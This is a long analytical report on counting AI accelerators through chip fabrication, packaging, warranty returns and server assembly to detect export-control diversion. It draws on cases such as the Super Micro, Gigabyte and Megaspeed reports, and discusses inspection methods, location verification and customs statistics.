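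Die size explains some of the disagreement over SMIC's seven-nanometre yields. In *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*, the research firm SemiAnalysis rejected claims that the yield was only 10% and described SMIC's yields as good. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), writing for the same firm in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, call these yields poor, partly because large dies such as the Ascend are inherently difficult. Both descriptions could be fair. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-processor example, the Poisson model gives a yield of 70% for the phone chip, 35% for a 400 mm² die, and 18% for a 665 mm² die like those in the 910C. Huawei chose roughly 400 mm² for its Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

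With yield estimates this far apart, wafer counts are a poor guide to China's output. By the formula above, a wafer holds about 77 dies of 665 mm². On 100,000 wafers, the difference between a 30% and a 40% yield is about 770,000 dies, enough for 385,000 packages. Sales figures can't settle the yield either, because the same output could come from a few wafers with a good yield or many with a poor one. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* treats that target as a test of SMIC's process, but Cambricon could meet it either way.

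SMIC would also be difficult to inspect because its yield may be changing quickly. If it is climbing from 30% to 70% in two years, it gains an average of more than one and a half percentage points a month. A report that was one month out of date would then hide as many chips as understating the yield by the same amount on purpose.

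## Accounting for scrap, rework and warranty returns

A die that passes wafer test can still be scrapped later, and a customer can return a broken accelerator. Events like these change a site's chip count for legitimate reasons, so they can also be used to explain away a missing chip. The table lists the main ones, with the record that should account for each.

| Event | Record that closes the entry | How a false record could show |
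|---|---|---|
| Failed package | Destruction certificate listing its die IDs | Remains are missing, or one of its dies turns up in a working accelerator |
| Salvaged part | Stock entry naming the package it came from | More parts salvaged than the failed packages contained |
| Engineering sample | Laboratory's receipt, then return or destruction | Laboratory can't produce the sample |
| Reworked board | Accelerator serial numbers before and after repair | A number changes without a scrap entry |
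| Warranty return | Supplier's receipt of the faulty serial number | Nothing arrives, or a different chip does |
| Replacement | Its serial number paired with the faulty one | Two replacements for one failure |
| Spare | Installation record naming the unit it replaced | Spares run down faster than accelerators fail |
| Refurbished unit | New test result under the old serial number | The unit appears as new production |
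| Retired unit | Destruction certificate or buyer's receipt | Buyer can't produce the unit |

Most of these events move a unit between accounts, and the total falls only when somebody destroys one. For example, when a server maker replaces a broken connector on a board, the number of accelerators shouldn't change. But if it swaps the whole board, it may send several working accelerators back to the factory, so the record has to list them all.

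### Failed packages

At a 97% yield, the illustrative packaging line loses 30,225 packages a year. These contain 241,800 HBM stacks and 60,450 dies that had passed wafer test.

An honest packager could have anywhere from 10,000 to 50,000 failures from the same number of starts, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a yield range of 95–99% for mature CoWoS. CoWoS-L, the newer version introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, began with lower yields, and Epoch AI still assumes they are lower. A new product therefore gives a packager a good excuse for extra scrap when inspectors have no earlier results to compare it with.

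A packager could record 10,000 good packages as failures without making its yield look implausible. But if inspectors asked to see the scrap, it would have to show them 40,225 dead packages, and it would have only 30,225. If it made up the difference with dummies, a random sample of ten would have a 90% chance of finding one, by the IAEA's sampling formula. With 300 dummies, the sample would have to be about 230 for the same chance.

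A careful cheat could build dummies from dies that failed wafer test. These would look right in an X-ray, and checking their electronic IDs would expose only some of them. The dummies would also need memory, and using real HBM stacks would create a discrepancy in the memory account.

Packagers also have a reason to try to salvage HBM from failed packages, because it is expensive. Recovering half the stacks scrapped in the example would provide enough memory for about 15,000 more packages. Those stacks would go uncounted if they had already been written off.

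A package can also fail final test and still compute. One with a dead memory stack may be impossible to sell as a B200 but might still be useful to a smuggler's customer. Inspectors should test a sample of the rejects to see what they can do, and treat working ones as accelerators until they are destroyed.

### How often accelerators fail in use

Most published figures count interruptions to training, many of which don't lead to a replacement. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions it lists. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3.3 faults a year for every 100 GPUs. Including all PCIe device faults, a category that covers storage drives as well as some GPU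 problems, would raise the figure to 5.2.

The best-known older figure, from Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, is much higher. Lockwood lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from HBM in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, which together come to about 9 a year per 100 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the decline in faulty GPUs partly to fixes for specific problems and partly to the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs.

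Newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports ten GPU failures, identified by error codes, in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, equivalent to 13 a year per 100 GPUs. But for each of those codes, Nvidia prescribes restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server, none of which removes a chip from the building.

*Leto* (2026) cites two estimates of the share of failures that need only a restart on the same hardware. At ByteDance, the share was 22.7% across 19 large training jobs. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, it was 73%. The remaining failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, so replacements accounted for only part of the remainder.

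At Meta's rate, the illustrative year's 977,275 accelerators would have about 32,000 faults in their first full year of use. Excluding failures that a restart would fix leaves about 25,000 using ByteDance's share, or fewer than 9,000 using the other study's. The calculations below assume 25,000 returns a year, which is probably too high for these chips. However, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor, although these rates aren't specific to accelerators.

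Returns also grow with the number of accelerators in use. If the illustrative chain made the same number each year and nobody retired any, returns would reach 125,000 a year once five years' output was in service. That is about four times the packaging scrap and 13% of annual production.

Nvidia's warranty returns are already substantial, but its accounts report them only in dollars. According to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026), the company's warranty claims rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025. Nvidia reported using $189 million of its warranty reserve in the quarter to April 2026 and $401 million, about 0.4% of its revenue, in the quarter to July (Nvidia's filing). Nvidia presumably knows how many units these sums cover, but an inspector can't work that out from the dollar figures, because the same amount could pay for a few expensive boards or many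 small repairs.

### Replacements that ship before the faulty unit returns

Data centre operators don't like to wait for repairs, so suppliers often send the replacement before the faulty unit is returned. NVIDIA's advance replacement service gives customers ten days to ship the faulty equipment back. Until they do, they have both units.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators and its supplier holds 500 spares. One hundred accelerators fail, and the supplier later refurbishes 60 of them and destroys 40.

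| Point in time | Data centre: working | Data centre: faulty | Supplier | Destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failures | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 10,500 |
| Replacements have arrived | 10,000 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 10,500 |
| Faulty units have gone back | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 10,500 |
| Supplier has finished its work | 10,000 | 0 | 460 | 40 | 10,500 |

The total stays at 10,500 throughout. But an inspector who treated every shipment as a sale would credit the data centre with 10,100 accelerators and find only 10,000 working. If the supplier then sent out the 60 refurbished units, the inspector would count those twice as well. (Refurbished replacements are a normal part of the trade. NVIDIA reserves the right to use them under the warranty for its DGX Spark desktop computer.)

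To prevent double counting, an accelerator should enter the production account once, when it passes final test, and keep the same serial number for life. Every later shipment should be recorded as a transfer. A faulty unit stays on the customer's account until the supplier records its arrival or an inspector certifies its destruction. If there are 25,000 returns a year and each takes ten days, about 700 faulty units would be waiting to go back at any time, or about 2,000 if each took a month. Since each has a serial number and an open claim, an inspector can ask to see any of them.

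Without this rule, a customer could report a working accelerator as broken, collect the replacement and sell the original. Ordinary commercial terms do little to prevent this. For networking hardware, NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support* treats customers who miss the ten-day return deadline as having bought the replacement, unless they meet certain conditions, so the customer pays for the extra unit but keeps it. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) lets owners of some of its own-brand DGX servers keep certain defective parts that might hold sensitive data. A retained accelerator should stay on the owner's account. The security argument for keeping an accelerator is weaker than for keeping a storage drive, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

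US export law already has a rule much like the one chip accounts need. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets exporters send replacement parts abroad without a separate licence, but only one for one, and only for equipment that was exported lawfully. The old part must be destroyed or promptly returned, and the new one can't improve the equipment's performance. But the duty to keep a certificate of destruction or return applies only to a few categories, such as explosives detectors and some military goods. Extending that duty to AI accelerators would be a modest change.

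The same rule bars exporters from building up extra spares abroad, though they can replace authorised spares as customers use them. The limit matters because NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support Services* allows DGX customers to buy spares and manage them on site. At the illustrative return rate, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators needs about 256 replacements a year. A stock of 1,000 spares would last nearly four years, so an inspector should ask why the data centre holds that many.

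### Witnessed destruction

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty counts a broken chip until inspectors certify its destruction, a rule with precedents in arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other. Under the later START treaty, the US Air Force cut up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for about three months so Russian satellites could see them.

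Accelerators are much smaller and more numerous than missiles. The illustrative packaging line scraps about 580 packages a week, so in less than five weeks it would scrap more packages than the total number of missiles. Satellites could not see any of this, but an inspector could watch a week's scrap being destroyed in one visit. The missile treaty let the owners remove warheads and guidance systems first, but a chip rule would have to make sure that the dies and memory were still in the package when it reached the shredder.

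After packages are shredded, nobody can tell from the fragments whether there were 900 or 1,000 of them. Inspectors would have to check the serial numbers beforehand and then stay for the shredding. Alternatively, the firm could punch a hole through every die and memory stack and keep the remains until the next stocktake. Punching seems better because inspectors could still count the remains if they had doubts later.

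Destroying returned chips immediately would also make it harder for engineers to find out why they failed. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023) describes reproducing and confirming the fault as one aim of its returns process for data-centre GPUs. Returned units could therefore go into a sealed store with a deadline for repair or destruction. Nuclear accounting has a comparable category, retained waste, for stored material that is currently unrecoverable. The operator removes this material from the active inventory but must report it if it comes back into use.

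Inspectors could also use the engineers' test results, since a customer whose "broken" accelerators usually work may be making too many warranty claims. Some working returns are normal because many faults disappear after a restart. Most importantly, each working return should go back into stock under its old serial number.

Few accelerators seem to have been retired so far. The blogger Goedecke reports that the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. When owners do retire accelerators, many will still be worth more resold than recycled. Whoever keeps the count should record those resales as transfers and keep the chips in the count.

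### Rejected and repaired chips back on the market

Rejected chips sometimes get back into trade. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne describes a case at a previous employer. Customers were returning faulty devices, and an investigation found that these had failed a test somewhere in the supply chain. Somebody had picked up the rejects and distributed them anyway. The company found out only because customers returned them, which wouldn't happen with a diverted accelerator that worked.

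In 2012 a US Senate committee described how workers in southern China stripped old chips from discarded circuit boards and removed their markings so that dealers could sell them as new. Some of these parts ended up in American military equipment.

Reporting on AI accelerators in China covers repair rather than scrap. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, found about a dozen small companies there repairing Nvidia chips. Most of the chips were H100s, which the United States had banned from sale to China before their launch. One company said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, a small fraction of the price of a new accelerator. Another company could repair up to 200 chips a month.

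Neither the rejected devices nor the repair trade is an example of AI accelerators being diverted through scrap on a large scale. The article on rejects doesn't identify the devices, and the H100s had already reached China before anyone there repaired them. But as long as nobody compares scrap records with production, such diversion could easily go unnoticed.

Independent repair also makes warranty claims less useful for detecting diversion. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, but elsewhere it usually replaces faulty GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years. A smuggler's customer who returned a chip to Nvidia would reveal its serial number, and a claim from the wrong country or company would expose the diversion. Customers can avoid that risk by using a local repair shop.

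The number of repairs might give a rough idea of how many chips are in use, but the estimate depends heavily on the failure rate. At full capacity, the two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year. Trade sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so the firms could maintain 17,000 to 42,000 chips. At Meta's fault rate, they could maintain about 250,000. Some of the chips may also be A100s that Chinese companies bought legally before the ban, and the calculation leaves out the other ten or so repair firms.

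## Counting accelerators at server assembly

After final test, inspectors can check serial numbers and no longer have to guess the yield. But the accelerators are harder to follow, because many firms build them into servers, and the buyers include cloud companies, distributors, resellers and firms that rent out computing power.

### Boards, servers and racks

The illustrative chain puts eight accelerators in each server, but real products vary. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators that work together as one machine. The illustrative year's 977,275 accelerators would fill 122,159 eight-accelerator servers or 13,573 such racks. An accelerator count inferred from a number of "systems" can therefore be wrong by a factor of nine if the reader assumes the wrong product.

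InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation, describes an order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips at $1.52 billion. That could mean 3,520 accelerators if each system is an eight-accelerator server, or 31,680 if each is a 72-accelerator rack. The systems were presumably racks, because the price of about $3.5 million each is far too high for an eight-accelerator server. Shipping records should list the number of accelerators in each server, their model and their serial numbers, so that inspectors don't have to infer the count from the price.

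After a server leaves the factory, a buyer can also remove the board that carries the accelerators, sell it and keep the rest of the machine. The number of servers stays the same, so the accounting has to track the accelerators.

Distributors may hold complete servers for weeks before reselling them. If server makers report shipping 122,159 servers and data centres report receiving 118,000, the other 4,159 may be in distributors' warehouses. Every distributor therefore needs its own account, even if it resells the servers unopened. So does a company that buys servers for its own use and later sells some of them.

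### Is this the weakest stage?

A few large firms may assemble most of the servers, which would make this stage easier to monitor than the number of firms suggests. If, for illustration, ten companies assembled 95% of the servers, auditing those ten would cover about 116,000 servers. The remaining 6,100 would contain 49,000 accelerators, enough to interest a smuggler. But the chip designer knows which firms it sold those accelerators to, so inspectors would have a list of small assemblers to visit.

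The known cases also suggest that diversion happens after assembly. In 2024 a Reuters investigation found that Chinese entities had bought servers containing restricted Nvidia chips through local resellers. The servers were made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro. Reuters couldn't establish whether the resellers had acquired them before Washington tightened its restrictions. All three makers are large companies that should know how many servers they built and whom they billed. In the more recent cases below, the servers were also allegedly diverted after a recognised company had built and sold them.

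The weakest point is therefore probably the handover from the first buyer to the data centre. Concentration among server makers still helps because it gives inspectors a reliable list of what was sold and to whom, though it doesn't guarantee that the people running those companies are honest.

### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

The most detailed public account of this kind of diversion comes from a criminal case in New York. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, and a court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators, as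 Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers and pose as the final user. The manufacturer assembled many of these servers in the United States, sent them to its buildings in Taiwan and then delivered them to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

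The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million of these servers went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025. It gives no figure for other periods, though news reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. At $31,000 per accelerator, the H100 price used earlier, $510 million would buy about 16,000 accelerators and $2.5 billion about 81,000. The real numbers are probably lower, since a server contains other expensive parts and some of these accelerators were newer models.

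To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. They showed some of these to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers, which they moved onto replicas and boxes.

Only Sun has admitted guilt. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The March indictment had charged Sun with all but obstruction. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super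 Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and pleaded not guilty, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Patel also reports that the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when the court unsealed the indictment.

The claims about Liaw and Chang are therefore still allegations. Sun's plea doesn't prove them or establish how much of the $2.5 billion of equipment reached China.

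If the prosecutors are right, the counts would have matched at every stage up to the warehouse. The manufacturer built and shipped the servers, and the buyer confirmed receiving them. The buyer then allegedly overstated its closing stock to hide the gap left by its secret shipments. To use invented figures, a buyer that received 2,000 eight-accelerator servers and sent 1,900 to China could replace them with dummies and still report 2,000 in stock.

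| What the inspector does | Servers found | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the boxes | 2,000 | 0 |
| Reads the serial number stickers | 2,000 | 0 |
| Switches on every server | 100 | 1,900 servers, or 15,200 accelerators |

The inspector would need to switch on only a random sample of the 2,000 servers. A single server chosen at random has a 95% chance of being a dummy. If only 100 were dummies, the inspector would need to test 46 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. Testing 46 servers is still much less work than reading 2,000 stickers, and much more informative.

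The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes a separate case in which three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, to ship to China through Thailand. The scheme may have ended before any chips went missing. A seller that refuses such an order ships no chips, so there is no diversion to detect. The seller's account also balances if it fills the order, and the gap appears only when someone looks for the chips in Thailand.

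### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced one of its racks within days of a news report. In late November 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The site is linked to Alice Huang, founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identified the equipment as a GB300 NVL72 rack made by Gigabyte.

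Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It didn't name the customer and said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents, although headlines describe the rack as found in China. Someone could in principle have copied those numbers from elsewhere. Gigabyte's records confirm that the numbers belong to real equipment, but they don't show where it is now. As of 30 November, the company said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it. The report of diversion is unresolved and at a much earlier legal stage than the Super Micro case.

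Comparing Gigabyte's shipments with its customer's receipts would probably have shown no gap, because the customer presumably received the rack. Only a count of what the customer had installed in Malaysia would have shown that the 72 accelerators were missing. Gigabyte's records were evidently good enough to trace them, but about a year passed before anyone gave the company a reason to look. Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same customer in the meantime.

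Reuters also found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise financing. Much of it was listed at the same data centre. Smugglers' customers want to hide such equipment from the exporter, but they want lenders to know about it when they use it to raise financing. Loan records could therefore help inspectors find accelerators missing from the accounts, although borrowers may exaggerate what they own.

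### Megaspeed's imports and its installed chips

Megaspeed is a much larger case, and the public evidence mainly covers its purchases and imports. It has bought $4.6–4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. To find out whether any are missing, investigators would need to compare import records with a count of the working accelerators in its data centres and of those it had lawfully resold, returned or scrapped.

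*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that American investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list the next month, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site inspection. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company kept importing Nvidia chips after it was put on the list. At the average price of Megaspeed's earlier purchases, $787 million would buy about 23,000 GPUs, which an inspection in mid-2025 couldn't have counted.

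Nvidia can stop selling to a company, but that company may still buy Nvidia hardware from server makers, and Nvidia's sales ledger may not show those purchases. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters showed Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from several suppliers, including a unit of Gigabyte. If server makers reported serial numbers and buyers to a common register, Nvidia or an inspector could notice such sales quickly.

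On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled American technology, and the department will normally refuse. In the rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any occurred, although some headlines give diversion to China as the reason for the listing. The listing is an administrative decision, not a conviction. Investigations in Singapore and the United States are continuing, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Huang left in August 2025.

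Some of the company's business might leave no gap in the chip counts. Reuters obtained internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts, including large rental deals with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The 440 systems mentioned earlier were part of one such deal. InternetUA notes that the records don't prove that the hardware reached China or that Chinese firms used it remotely. Alibaba says that Apex never broke American export rules. If a Chinese company did rent accelerators in Malaysia, a perfect inventory would still show every one of them where it should be. Finding out who uses them requires a separate check.

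| Case | Status in early December 2026 | First balance likely to show a gap, if the reports are right |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang was a fugitive in March | Buyer's receipts against working servers in its warehouses |
| Attempted purchase through Thailand | Three people charged | None if no chips moved; otherwise seller's shipments against installed chips in Thailand |
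| Gigabyte rack | Gigabyte traced the shipment; customer not named | Customer's receipts against accelerators installed in Malaysia |
| Megaspeed | On the Entity List; investigations continuing; denies wrongdoing | Its purchases against installed chips, after lawful resales and returns |

### Checks on delivery

The simplest improvement is to match serial numbers at both ends of a delivery. The server maker would send the electronic IDs of the accelerators in each server to a register, and the data centre would read them again on arrival. This confirmation has to come from the building where the servers will run, because a company that buys servers in order to smuggle them will also sign for them.

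Matching individual units also avoids false alarms about goods in transit. If a server takes 30 days to get from its maker to a data centre, about 10,000 of the illustrative year's servers, containing 80,000 accelerators, are in transit at any time. Inspectors who had only totals would have to estimate that number. With serial numbers and shipping dates, they can ignore recent shipments and ask about the ones that are late.

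Servers in storage also need a deadline. An AI server earns no revenue in a warehouse, so an owner who keeps thousands of them there should have a good reason. Some owners will have one, such as a delay in connecting a new building to the power grid. An inspector can visit both the building and the warehouse to check.

Server makers could also hold back a customer's next order until its last one had been confirmed as installed. This would have given Gigabyte a reason to ask about the rack before sending the same customer anything more. Honest buyers would dislike the delay, and a server maker that imposed it alone might lose business to competitors, so governments would probably have to apply the rule to all server makers at once.

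### Switching on the servers and counting again

A dummy can carry a genuine sticker but can't do an accelerator's work, so the inspector should run a demanding calculation, whose normal duration is known, on randomly chosen servers. A server with only four working accelerators would take longer than one with eight. If each accelerator also holds a secret cryptographic key, the inspector can send it a random number to sign and check the signature against the register. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old answer.

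The server has to be off the network during this test. Otherwise a dummy could forward the inspector's request to a real accelerator in Shanghai and return a valid signature. Power may also be a problem, since an eight-accelerator server can need around 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary warehouse socket provides. Inspectors could bring equipment for testing a few units or send a random selection to a site with enough power.

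Even a thorough test only shows where the accelerators were that day. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly left for China within a few weeks. Inspectors would discover a sudden diversion about six weeks later on average if they took stock every three months, and about six months later if they did so annually. By then it may be too late to recover the chips, but the next sale could still be stopped.

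Repeat visits should come at short notice and, like the opening count, cover all of an owner's sites on the same day, because an owner can reuse dummies. Prosecutors say some of those prepared for the August 2025 audit appeared again at the Commerce Department's inspection.

Random sampling from a national list is less efficient than it would be if losses were evenly scattered, because one fraudulent buyer may account for thousands of missing accelerators while hundreds of honest data centres account for none. Inspectors should therefore take at least a small sample from every large buyer and visit resellers, new companies and owners of long-stored servers more often.

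### Asking a chip where it is

An accelerator can also help to verify its own location between visits. A trusted computer at a known place sends it a random number, the accelerator signs the number with its secret key, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

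If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the accelerator is no more than 500 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. (A direct radio link could be about a third faster, which still isn't nearly enough to fool the test.)

A slow reply proves much less, because congestion on an ordinary network can delay messages from a nearby building. An accelerator that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all. Inspectors would therefore treat slow or missing replies as reasons to visit. The method also requires the key to stay inside the chip, since an attacker who extracted it could leave a copy of the key in Malaysia and send the accelerator elsewhere.

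This kind of check complements an inventory well. It can cover every connected accelerator daily at little cost, so inspectors can limit their visits to the ones it can't confirm. Like a serial ledger, though, it would miss unregistered accelerators.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters to report evidence that a chip had been diverted. In the Gigabyte case, a location check could have prompted questions soon after the rack stopped responding from Malaysia. The bill would have less effect on accelerators already abroad, unless their makers could add location verification through a software update.

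### The November licensing rule

The American rule of 19 November 2026 is in force, although the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster explain that its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries also covers transfers within those countries. A Malaysian distributor may therefore need a licence to resell a server to another Malaysian company. This matters for the accounts because the first buyer's records would otherwise end at that resale.

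The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

A licence permits a company to send goods to a stated user but doesn't prove that they arrived. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly had false documents stating that it was the final user, and a similar company could try to obtain a licence with such documents. Governments could enter each licence in the accounts as an expected delivery, with the number of accelerators and the destination, and close the entry only when the data centre has confirmed the accelerators' IDs.

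The rule also addresses rented computing power. Before November, American export controls didn't stop foreign data centres from renting accelerators to Chinese companies, a position the bureau had set out in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (the computing power of about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

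It applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several connected buildings. Data centres that already provided this much to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Checking compliance will require customer contracts and usage logs as well as hardware counts, which give an upper limit on the computing power an operator could have rented out.

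## Checking the totals against trade statistics and company revenue

The ledgers needed for chip accounts are private, but some rough checks don't require any company's cooperation. Customs services publish the value of goods that cross their borders, and listed companies publish their revenue. These figures are mostly in dollars and combine accelerators with other products, so they can reveal only large discrepancies. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 1% error in that figure would equal the value of about 46,000 H100s at the $31,000 price used earlier.

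### Two records of the same shipment

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Statisticians call these two records mirror statistics. If X is the value the exporting country reports and M the value the importing country reports, the gap as a share of their average is

Asymmetry = (M − X) ÷ [(M + X) ÷ 2]

The result is zero if the two countries agree, +200% if only the importer recorded the trade and −200% if only the exporter did. A large positive figure might mean exporters hid goods from their own customs service. A large negative one might mean the goods went somewhere else, or importers hid them to avoid a tariff.

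But honest trade also produces gaps, for several reasons:

| Cause | How it creates a gap |
|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | Exporting countries usually value goods at departure. Most importing countries add the cost of getting them there. |
| Re-exports | Goods travel through a third country. The importer records where they were made, while the exporter may record only their first stop. |
| Timing | Goods leave in one reporting period and arrive in the next. |
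| Valuation | Buyer and seller declare different prices, or the two countries use different exchange rates. |
| Misclassification | The two declarations describe the same goods differently. |

Freight matters little for accelerators, which are expensive for their weight, but timing can matter a good deal. The world's AI-related imports fell by 17% between January and February 2022 in a monthly series from the Federal Reserve (2026), so a delay of a few weeks can noticeably change a monthly comparison.

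Longer delays happen too. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Hong Kong and the mainland publish separate trade statistics, so these chips could appear in Hong Kong's imports long before they appeared in the mainland's, if they ever did. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion.

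Misclassification can be deliberate. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of servers with AI chips, falsely declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the shipment had left and the buyer had declared it correctly, the importing country would have recorded servers where Malaysia had recorded electric components.

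### Which customs codes cover accelerators

Customs declarations identify goods by a Harmonized System code, whose first six digits are the same in nearly every country. No six-digit code is specific to AI hardware.

| Code | AI hardware it may include | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processor dies, packaged accelerators | Processors and controllers for phones, cars and appliances |
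| 8542.32 | HBM stacks | All other memory chips |
| 8473.30 | Accelerator boards | Gaming graphics cards, motherboards and other computer parts |
| 8471.50 | AI servers | Ordinary servers and other processing units |
| 8471.80 | Some accelerator cards and related hardware | Other units of data-processing machines |

Nvidia uses customs code 8471.50 for its systems and 8473.30 for accelerators and graphics cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) instead uses 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers, which gives 2023 world imports of $304 billion for chips and $35 billion for servers. An analyst who used OEC's codes would miss any server declared under 8471.50.

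The processor figure is also far too large to be mostly AI chips, since Nvidia's entire revenue in the year to January 2024 was $61 billion. World Trade Atlas warns that its own group of trade codes can't separate accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, so the total should not be read as a count of AI chips.

The customs code covering a chip also changes as the chip moves down the supply chain. Once it is inside a server, customs records the server instead of the chip. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025) reports that the United States sells South Korea more chips than it buys from there, although South Korea is one of the world's most important chipmakers. This change of code is probably part of the reason.

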